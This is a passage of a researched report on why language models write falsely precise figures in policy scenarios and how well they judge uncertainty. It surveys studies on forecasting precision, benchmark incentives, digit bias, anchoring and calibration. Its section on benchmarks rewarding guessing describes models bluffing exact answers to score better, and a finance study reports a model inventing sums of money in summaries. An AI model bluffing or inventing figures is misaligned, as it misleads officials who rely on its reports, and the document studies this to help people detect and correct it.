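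Some critics of storylines go further and argue that detailed scenarios make people overconfident about the whole future. After reading a vivid account of how an outcome could happen, people find it harder to imagine other ways it could happen. They may then underestimate the range of possible futures, although the scenarios were meant to help them see more of it.

A detailed story loses less probability when its details all follow from one underlying change. If each of the five developments is 95% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story still has a 77% chance. The Climate Change Science Program makes a similar point about vague details. "High growth" covers many outcomes, so a story containing it need not be improbable. If readers take it literally, an exact figure such as 7.3% unemployment covers far fewer outcomes than a range such as 4% to 12%. Tversky and Kahneman added causes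 to their stories rather than more precise numbers, so their results do not directly show that an exact figure makes a scenario feel more likely.

### What precise probabilities are worth

Vague wording can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the story and measures how much information forecasters lose when they replace numbers with broad categories.

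Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. If someone gives an event a 60% chance, the score is 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

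They then rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and scored it again. With three equal categories, roughly matching "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, a 70% forecast became 83.3%. With two, it became 75%. The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
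| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their average loss from rounding to two categories was 562%, far above the median, but a small change can produce a percentage that large when the original score is close to zero. The medians are more reliable, and they still show that the best forecasters lost much more from rounding than untrained individuals, who lost almost nothing with seven categories.

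These results are good evidence that numerical probabilities for political events can be informative, but they don't justify unlimited precision. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 categories of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. That supports treating 60% and 70% as different forecasts, but not 61% and 62%.

The results also do not automatically carry over to scenarios. The tournament's organisers wrote every question so that a judge could later record the answer, but the conditions in a scenario may never occur. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar benefits at different time horizons within the tournament, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether precision helps over several years. Policy scenarios often extend five or more years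 ahead.

The forecasters also had practice, since the analysis included only people who made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. Those who answered more questions tended to benefit more from precision, though this was partly because small losses are easier to detect with more forecasts. Some had received an hour of training in probability, which helped. Friedman and colleagues expect professional analysts to do at least as well, but how officials react to numerical probabilities is a separate question.

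The study also concerns the probability of an event, not the size of a quantity. It could support saying that unemployment has a 70% chance of exceeding 7%, but it provides no direct evidence on whether a writer should put unemployment at 7.3%.

Rounding loses information only if the original number contained some. The volunteers chose each probability after thinking about the question, so their 70% often meant something different from 80%. If a language model writes 7.3% without any estimate behind it, rounding to 7% loses no information. Researchers could test whether a model's digits carry information by rounding its forecasts in the same way, but they would need questions whose outcomes can be checked.

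## Why language models write specific numbers

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or groups of digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one, usually one of the most probable. Suppose a model has written "unemployment reaches 7." in the middle of a sentence, so a digit has to come next. The model might give 1, 3 and 6 nearly the same probability, but the reader sees only the digit the software picked. A human forecaster with no reason to prefer 7.3% to 7.6% would probably write "about 7%".

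That explains how a model produces an arbitrary digit, but not why it started writing a decimal. Researchers have studied five likely causes of invented or overconfident statements. Their studies used company reports, quiz questions, arithmetic and scientific papers rather than policy scenarios, so applying the results to scenarios requires inference.

### Imitating policy reports

Policy reports are full of figures, and a model trained to continue text learns what usually comes next in each kind of document. If an official asks for a scenario in the style of a ministry's report, the model may supply figures simply because such reports contain them. The best evidence that a style of writing can lead to invented figures comes from finance.

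In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) took Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and trained a copy of it further on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. The examples taught the terminology, tone and layout of company reports but included no exercises in calculation. Both versions then summarised 240 financial texts. Half of these contained no sums of money or other absolute quantities, although some gave percentages, so any sum of money in a summary of those 120 texts was invented.

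The original model added a sum of money to one of the 120 summaries, while the finance-trained version did so in 116. Many of the finance-trained version's figures were stock phrases that it repeated whatever the text was about. Across all 240 texts, "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of its summaries and "USD 1033 million" in 28%. The second figure looks accurate to the nearest million.

The two versions differed only in the extra training, so learning the style caused the invented figures in this model. The original almost always left such figures out, which shows that a general-purpose model can do so. But a summary should contain only what its source contains, while a scenario calls for new material, so the original might have invented more figures if Li and Liu had asked it for a story about 2031. Today's much larger models could plausibly learn to include figures from policy writing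 in the same way, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of invented facts, with one part for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict another person's, and knowing other enrolment figures is little help in predicting how many people enrolled in one retraining scheme in one year.

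The first part of the argument compares writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors. They use the model itself to sort them, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. They then prove that

*share of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly − V/E − δ*

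where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. V/E is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore also write wrong ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes. A related result puts a number on this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

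A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know". Developers could teach it to do so in the second stage, post-training, but most of the tests they use to compare models give no credit for that answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a birthday picked at random, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has an expected score of about 0.003.

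Taking marks off for wrong answers changes the result. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score of a guess is

*p − k(1 − p)*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A test designer who wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The table shows the threshold for four penalties, and what each does to a guess with a 60% chance of being right.

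| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 produces a threshold of about 67%.)

They examined ten widely used benchmarks on subjects from mathematics to software repair. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model marked the answers against a rubric that allowed partial credit.

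This kind of marking also favours exact answers over approximate ones. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam by writing "September 30" when they know only that the answer is "sometime in autumn". They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Likewise, if the correct answer to a numerical question is 6.1%, a grader looking for that figure gives no credit for "between 5% and 7%", so a model does better by guessing a single value to a tenth of a point.

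The arithmetic is certain, and the benchmarks' marking rules are public. It is less certain that the marking explains why models guess, because Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and do not train the same model under both rules. Applying the argument to scenarios also requires assuming that a model that learns to give exact answers to quiz questions will do the same in stories, where nobody marks an unemployment rate for 2031 against an answer key. Kalai and colleagues also exclude fiction from the falsehoods that post-training should remove, so a model that never invented a fact could still invent figures when asked for a scenario.

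### Digits that are common in training text

In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte collection of text used to train open models, and asked whether models reproduce it where it does not apply.

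To find out, they assembled seven kinds of mathematics problem, with more than a thousand examples of each, chosen so that the correct answers contained every digit from 0 to 9 equally often. A model that always answered correctly would use each digit 10% of the time. All six open models they tested used small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits, while 8 and 9 were much too rare.

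The skew was stronger in the mistakes. Shao and colleagues counted how often each digit appeared as the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer, and the counts followed Benford's law closely. This makes sense if a correct calculation determines most digits and the preference for small digits has more influence when the calculation fails.

Shao and colleagues then looked inside the models. A model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can convert each layer's output into a provisional prediction of the next token. The preference for small digits appeared mainly in the last few layers. It came mostly from feed-forward neurons, each of which makes particular tokens more likely, and much less from the attention components, which bring in information from earlier in the text. When they added up the neurons' preferences for each digit, the totals correlated at 0.949 with how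 often the digits appeared in the training text.

Finally, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. On problems about whole-number roots, the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's answers fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, so those neurons clearly affect which digit the model writes.

It is less clear that these neurons cause many wrong answers. Across four models and four kinds of problem, switching them off changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points. When Qwen2.5-7B solved linear equations, it corrected 5.1% of answers but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, so it must have made about 4.4% of answers wrong that had been right. Shao and colleagues also accept they have not proved that the training text caused the skew. To do that, they would have to train models on texts with different digit frequencies.

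All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and were solving problems with correct answers. The study gives reason to suspect that when the evidence doesn't determine a digit, how often each digit appears in training text may influence which one the model writes. It does not explain why a model writes "7.3%" rather than "about 7%".

### Numbers already in the prompt

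A policy team's prompt usually contains numbers, such as current statistics or the forecasts that the OECD's recipe lets users add. Some of these should affect the draft. Today's unemployment rate, for example, is good evidence about next year's. Anchoring is a problem when an irrelevant number shifts the estimate, or when a relevant one shifts it too far.

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested how irrelevant numbers affect six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 50 factual questions, such as how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. Each question came after a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 64", the same sentence with 79, or no sentence. They measured the probability each model gave to nine possible answers, rather than having it write one, and how much the slot machine sentence changed those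 probabilities. Their measure adds up the sizes of the nine changes and halves the total, so it is 0 if nothing moved and 1 if all the probability moved to different answers.

The anchor shifted a model's probabilities less when the model had already put most of its probability on one answer. How close that answer was to the truth made no detectable difference to the size of the shift. High anchors shifted the probabilities more than low ones.

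In models trained to follow instructions, a high anchor raised the average estimate in 78% to 86% of cases, but a low anchor lowered it in only 50% to 64%. At the bottom of that range, a low anchor was as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, so some of the movement in the estimates was not anchoring in the usual sense. Owusu and Feldman also limited the models to nine answers, and a model writing freely might behave differently.

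If certainty protects against anchoring, figures about the future should be especially vulnerable, because no model can have memorised them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing how gpt-oss-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, answers general-knowledge questions and questions about invented quantities. Its anchoring index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. The median index was exactly 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, so the model typically ignored the anchor when it had a known answer and more or less repeated it when it had none. For 3% to 4% of the invented quantities, the model instead rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

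An invented quantity is an extreme case because the model had almost no information besides the anchor, so repeating it was not obviously a mistake. A model writing a scenario has more to go on, including past recessions and current unemployment, and a number in the prompt probably influences it less. But the result suggests how a team could mistake its own number for independent evidence. If an official asks for a scenario in which unemployment might pass 7% and the model returns 7.3%, the official has learned very little about unemployment.

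Studies disagree about whether more capable models resist anchors better. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that stronger GPT models followed numerical hints more consistently than weaker ones, according to Valencia-Clavijo's *Anchors in the Machine* (2025). *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) used 100 questions chosen because models were unlikely to know the answers. It also found widespread anchoring, but the effect was milder in larger models and in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

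*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families on 30 items covering several human biases. The reasoning model was no less biased in any family. Overall, the models tended to move in the opposite direction from people, except on anchoring. With only 30 items, the study could have missed a modest benefit from reasoning. Still, a policy team should not assume that a newer model will be unaffected by the numbers in its prompt.

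### Caveats lost in summaries

Models often summarise source documents before anyone uses them in a scenario, and a summary can omit the conditions under which a finding holds. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They tested the newest models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March 2025.

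Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop a quantity, so that a result about 75% of patients becomes a statement about patients in general. It can change the past tense to the present, which makes a result from one group sound permanently true of everyone. Or it can turn a finding into a recommendation. They compared each summary with the original text and did not check whether the evidence might have justified the broader conclusion.

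Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked ChatGPT-4o for summaries, 65 of the 100 contained one, which they count as an overgeneralisation rate of 45%. The rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B ran from 26% to 73%, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models had much lower rates, between −1% and 20%. (A negative rate means that the summaries contained fewer broad conclusions than the originals.) Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised DeepSeek's rate from 26% to 67% but lowered that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 4%.

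Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that human experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts.

Peters and Chin-Yee's results are direct evidence that models from early 2025 dropped qualifications, but not that they added digits. The most common change was removing a quantity, which makes a text less precise. A model would create false precision if it kept a central estimate but removed the range around it. Peters and Chin-Yee did not measure how often that happens. Their results make it plausible, though a model that tends to drop quantities might drop the estimate too.

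### Wrong figures about the present

A scenario about 2031 starts from current figures. If a model invents or alters one, the error can affect everything the team builds on it, and the mistake is harder to excuse because a correct figure usually exists.

In the other half of Li and Liu's experiment, the 120 source texts contained the right numbers, but the finance-trained version still invented sums of money in 69% of its summaries. It also altered figures, in one case replacing reported growth of 142% with stock values of 11% to 14%. Li and Liu's automatic check also flagged 12% of the original model's summaries, but they attribute those cases to an error in the check, which had counted correctly copied dollar amounts as inventions.

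More training in calculation did not help. Li and Liu trained another version of the model on about 500 financial questions and answers and 2,000 numerical exercises, as well as the examples of financial writing. It invented sums of money in 92% of its summaries of the same 120 texts. For all 240 texts, the rate was 90.8% in the paper's detailed results but 98% in its abstract.

The larger amount of training does not seem to be the reason. A version trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone had a lower rate, 65%, but partly because it kept repeating one sentence, which left less room for invented figures.

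Numerical exercises did improve the model's arithmetic when Li and Liu tested them separately. A version trained only on such exercises came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 financial calculations, while the original model did so on none. The ability to calculate a figure is evidently separate from the ability to recognise when to leave one out. A finance ministry that adapts a model to its own reports should therefore test it on documents with missing figures before assuming that the adapted version is safer. These rates come from one small model, so they do not show how often a leading general-purpose model invents figures.

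RAND, a US research institute, ran a test closer to policy work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to check claims against published policy research. The systems had to sort each claim into one of six categories of truthfulness. These categories distinguished, for example, partly inaccurate claims from unsupported ones, and allowed for claims that a reader could infer from the report. The systems chose the right category 48% to 54% of the time.

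The systems put only about half the claims in the right category. Random guessing would score about 17% if the six categories were equally common, so the systems were using a good deal of information from the reports. Among their errors, treating an inferred claim as one the report states outright is minor, but accepting a claim the report does not support could put a false statement in a briefing.

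The result is direct evidence about how models read policy documents, but it covers claims of every kind and does not give an error rate for figures. Abdurahaman and colleagues, who tested baseline systems, describe the testing as preliminary and recommend trying newer reasoning models, which may do better. Their findings still matter for civil servants who use a model to collect background for a scenario, because a model given the right report can fail to distinguish its findings from its tentative claims.

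Material invented by AI has already reached official documents. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a report that cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The best-known cases, like this one, involve citations and quotations rather than figures. That is weak evidence that invented figures are rarer, because a reader can discover a fake paper by searching for its title but has no such way to check a figure with no source.

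## How well models judge the width of their own uncertainty

A policy team that distrusts the 7.3% in the invented scenario could ask the model for a range instead. That would fix the false precision only if the range were about as wide as the evidence warrants. If the evidence supports 4% to 12% and the model gives "7.1% to 7.5%, with 90% confidence", the range is almost as misleading as the single figure, and the team may trust it more.

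Researchers can check how often a model's ranges contain the true answer only when that answer is known, so they have tested models on estimation puzzles, population statistics and forecasts of events that have since happened. These tests show whether models can judge their own uncertainty at all, but they are not direct evidence about scenarios. The ranges are usually too narrow, though by how much depends heavily on the questions.

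### Order-of-magnitude questions

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test built from the estimation questions of a science competition. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is about 10¹³, or ten trillion, and the test records only the exponent, 13. A model gives its range as two whole-number exponents, so "12 to 14" means between one trillion and 100 trillion. Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions to work out corrections and another 500 for testing.

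One paper tested three small, cheap models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok (Grok-3-mini according to the paper's text, Grok-4 Fast according to its results). When asked for 99% ranges, the models gave ranges that contained the right answer only about 65% of the time on average, so they missed about 35 times as often as they should have.

Asking GPT-4o mini for a higher confidence level barely improved its ranges. Its 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. An official who asked for a 99% range to be safe would have been hardly any safer than with a 90% range.

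The format may explain part of this, because a model could not widen a range slightly using whole-number exponents. The smallest increase in width came from multiplying the top of the range by ten or dividing the bottom by ten.

### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is easy to game, since "0% to 100%" contains every possible unemployment rate. Epstein and colleagues therefore also used the interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972:

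*score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true value*

The distance is zero if the true value lies inside the range. α is the share of misses allowed at the stated confidence level. For a 90% range it is 0.1, so each point of distance adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better. The table compares two 90% ranges for unemployment in the imaginary country.

| Unemployment turns out to be | Score of "4% to 12%" | Score of "7% to 8%" |
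|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | 8 | 1 |
| 9% | 8 | 21 |
| 13% | 28 | 101 |

The narrow range scores better if it contains the true value and much worse if it does not. Raising the upper end of a range increases the penalty for width, but it reduces the penalty for missing by 20 times as much if the true value lies higher still. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as there is more than a 1-in-20 chance that the true value lies above the range. The same applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side, as a 90% range should if it reflects what the forecaster believes. This makes the interval score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs.

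### The slice hypothesis

To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable probability distribution for the answer, but that each reply draws on only a slice of it, as if that slice were the whole distribution. In their account, the slice always holds the same share of the probability, but its position varies randomly from one reply to the next.

If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a stated 99% range covers 99% of 65%, or about 64%, and a stated 90% range covers about 59%. The table compares these predictions with GPT-4o mini's results. For the last column, Epstein and colleagues built the ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible exponent, instead of asking it to write a range.

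| Confidence requested | Predicted by a 65% slice | Ranges the model wrote | Ranges built from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

The hypothesis explains why coverage levels off far below 99%, but the match at 99% is weak evidence because the 65% was chosen to fit that plateau. The hypothesis also predicts that coverage should rise by about five points between 90% and 99%. It rose by one, with a dip in between. With 500 questions, each result has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the data cannot rule the hypothesis out. But they fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the model writes much the same range whatever confidence the user requests.

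The last column gives the hypothesis some support, since it suggests the model's probabilities contained more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote. But Epstein and colleagues say they also used the first 500 questions to adjust how spread out those probabilities were, which may account for some of the improvement. Coverage increased, but the interval score at 90% worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 because the ranges were wider than necessary.

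Asking each question many times would be a better test. If every reply draws on a different part of the model's distribution, the lowest and highest replies together should reveal the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a user can recover a correct 90% range by taking the 5th percentile of all the lower ends and the 95th percentile of all the upper ends. They do not report testing this in an experiment, and they dropped a related method because it required too much repeated sampling.

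### Forecasts of quantities by newer models

The FermiEval models were small even in 2025. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 larger models on a task closer to policy work. It used 1,000 numerical questions generated from news articles, with outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was about the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, in millions of ounces. The models could search about 320,000 articles from before that period, and then had to give a 90% range.

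None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 came last at 61.5%. Even the best model's intervals missed the true value about twice as often as they should have. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the shortfall has probably narrowed since.

These figures may overstate the models' ability. One sample question was how many deaths from a June 2025 Air India crash had been confirmed by that October. A model could have found most of the answer in the articles, which isn't possible for questions about 2031.

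Unlike GPT-4o mini, the newer models widened their ranges when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a higher confidence level, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%. The newer models also tended to give wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further off, so the widths partly reflected how hard the questions were.

The wording of the request mattered too. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage was 68%, compared with 75% when they asked for a 90% range. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 67% and 74%. An official who asks for "a range" will probably get a narrower one than if they had asked for a 90% range.

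Models' ranges were least reliable for large quantities. Most models' ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. For several models, the share for these large values was less than half. The number of people enrolling for retraining, which the invented scenario puts at 412,000, would be in the range above 100,000.

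### Models in place of experts

Analysts who need a probability distribution for a quantity that nobody has measured usually ask experts for one. Experts are scarce and expensive, and participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed using language models to replace or supplement them. A model used this way has to give good estimates of both the center and the spread of the distribution, because the spread affects every later calculation.

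*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about population statistics calculated from real datasets, such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers chose statistics that do not appear word for word in published sources, so the models could not simply recall them.

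The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Size made a large difference, with Claude Opus reaching 42.6% and the much smaller Claude Haiku 9.5%. Some misses came from bias as well as narrow ranges. On one set of health questions, the median estimate was 18.0%, but the median true value was 40.3%.

The wording of the questions may have made the results look worse. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval". In survey reports, that phrase usually describes only the error from questioning a sample instead of everyone, which is small in a large survey. A model that followed this convention would give a narrow range even if it had little idea of the answer. Many of the replies that Hobor and colleagues discarded were requests for clarification, which suggests that the questions were ambiguous.

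In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by telling models to express their uncertainty about the population figure, not how much individuals differ. They asked six models for full probability distributions for 178 statistics about health, company finance and the job market. They judged each central estimate by comparing it with an estimate from a few records drawn at random from the dataset behind the statistic.

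On average, a model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five real records. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer than five records did on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the job-market statistics. Against 30 records, it came closer on only 38%, 51% and 9%. A policy team might accept a model's estimate of this quality, even though it would not normally base a national figure on a survey of five people. The distributions were more useful when combined with data. Adding o4-mini's distribution to five real records improved the estimate in about 70% of cases.

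The spread of a distribution was a poor guide to its accuracy. For the health statistics, models tended to be more certain when they were closer to the truth, but this did not hold reliably for the other two subjects. The models were overconfident about company finance and underconfident about jobs, so a team cannot fix the problem by doubling the width of every range. Changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning made no important difference.

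Other researchers have had mixed results with extra reasoning. Qin and Andriushchenko found that increasing reasoning effort from low to high raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not raise GPT-5.1's. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit across their models. In a small trial, they also found that web search made Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro less accurate, though Qin and Andriushchenko found that searching news articles generally helped.

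Panels of simulated experts have a similar weakness. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) found that the average estimates of such panels were accurate, but the panellists' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

Models do much better when they only have to give the probability of an event. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on questions from prediction markets and questions about data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

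The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. But the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared people and AI systems on the same questions and found a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead had been 20 points.

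Single models can also be well calibrated on such questions, though not all are. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) compares models' forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed; 75% were. Claude's average forecast was 66% and GPT-5.5's was 71%, so both were slightly too pessimistic, but they and Gemini had much better Brier scores than a baseline that always forecast the overall completion rate. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored worse than the baseline.

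In the same work, forecasts typically moved by about two percentage points when the researchers repeated a question. A model that puts the chance at 63.4% might well give 65% on the next run, so the decimal carries no information. DeepSeek was far less stable, and its answer jumped between 0% and 100% in 21% of the trials in a repeated subset.

Stating confidence in an answer is a different task from judging the width of a range. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026) gave models 500 multiple-choice medical questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. GPT-5 got 82% to 84% right and was slightly underconfident, while GPT-4o was overconfident.

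None of this shows that a model can set the width of a numerical range. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench contains only yes-or-no questions, whereas most of Good Judgment's clients need a probability distribution over several outcomes or a continuous quantity. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in stressing what AI has not yet matched, but it is right about the format. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, planned to add questions about quantiles (the points that divide up a probability distribution) in the autumn of 2026.

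A team could build a range from yes-or-no questions by asking for the probability that unemployment will exceed 4%, then 5%, then 6% and so on. If the model gives a 95% chance of exceeding 4% and a 5% chance of exceeding 12%, its 90% range is 4% to 12%. This might produce better ranges than asking for one directly, since AI systems now answer yes-or-no questions well, but that is an inference from the forecasting results, and these tests did not measure it.

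### Correcting ranges with past misses

If a model's ranges are always too narrow, a user can measure by how much and widen them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this. For 90% ranges, one common version has four steps:

1. Collect past questions with known answers, and have the model give a 90% range for each.
2. Measure how far each true value lies outside its range. If it lies inside, count its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
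3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest. Add one to the number of questions, take 90% of the result, round up, and pick the distance at that position.
4. Add this distance to both ends of every new range.

Suppose a team has 19 past unemployment forecasts. It adds one to get 20, takes 90% of that to get 18, and picks the 18th smallest distance. If that distance is 1.5 percentage points, the team extends a new range of 6% to 8% by that much at each end, making it 4.5% to 9.5%.

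The method works whatever the reason for the model's overconfidence. If the new forecast is like the old ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest old distance is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90%. By the same arithmetic, the method needs at least 9 past cases for a 90% range, 19 for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range.

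In FermiEval, the correction brought all three models close to the requested coverage. It also improved the interval score at 99% by an average of 59%, because the score gained far more from fewer misses than it lost from wider ranges. Hobor and colleagues used a version that scales with each range's original width, and coverage came near 95% for most combinations of model and subject. They describe the corrected ranges as two to five times as wide as the originals, but their formula places each end two to five original widths from the estimate, which would make the ranges four to ten times as wide.

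Even with plenty of past cases, the guarantee holds only on average over all questions, so the corrected ranges could still be too narrow for difficult questions and too wide for easy ones. It also applies to only one model and one kind of question, so a team that switches to a new model has to measure the misses again.

### Why the correction transfers poorly to scenarios

The guarantee depends on the new case being like the past ones, so that nobody could tell from the distances alone which case was new. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. Governments write scenarios largely to prepare for conditions unlike the recent past. The team might find 19 old unemployment forecasts, but most would come from ordinary years, and their misses would probably be smaller than the miss in a year when companies automate clerical work faster than their staff can retrain.

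Most scenario quantities also never resolve, so no one can check whether the outcome fell within the estimated range. Lorenz and Fritz make the same point about sea-level rise under a specified emissions scenario. Even if the scenario's conditions occur, the single outcome is compatible with many different underlying probabilities.

The correction can still help with some figures in a scenario. For example, a statistical office will publish next year's unemployment rate. A team could record how often a model's ranges for such figures contain the published value, and widen later ranges accordingly. The same widening may not be enough for forecasts of 2031 figures.

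Models that do well on ordinary forecasts may not do as well on conditional ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on them. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement.

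A scenario usually goes further than a conditional forecast because it includes a causal claim. "If companies automate quickly, unemployment will be high" could be a good conditional forecast simply because companies automate most during recessions, when unemployment is high anyway. In a scenario, the same sentence usually means that automation itself raises unemployment. No single observed year can confirm that, because nobody can observe the same year without the automation.

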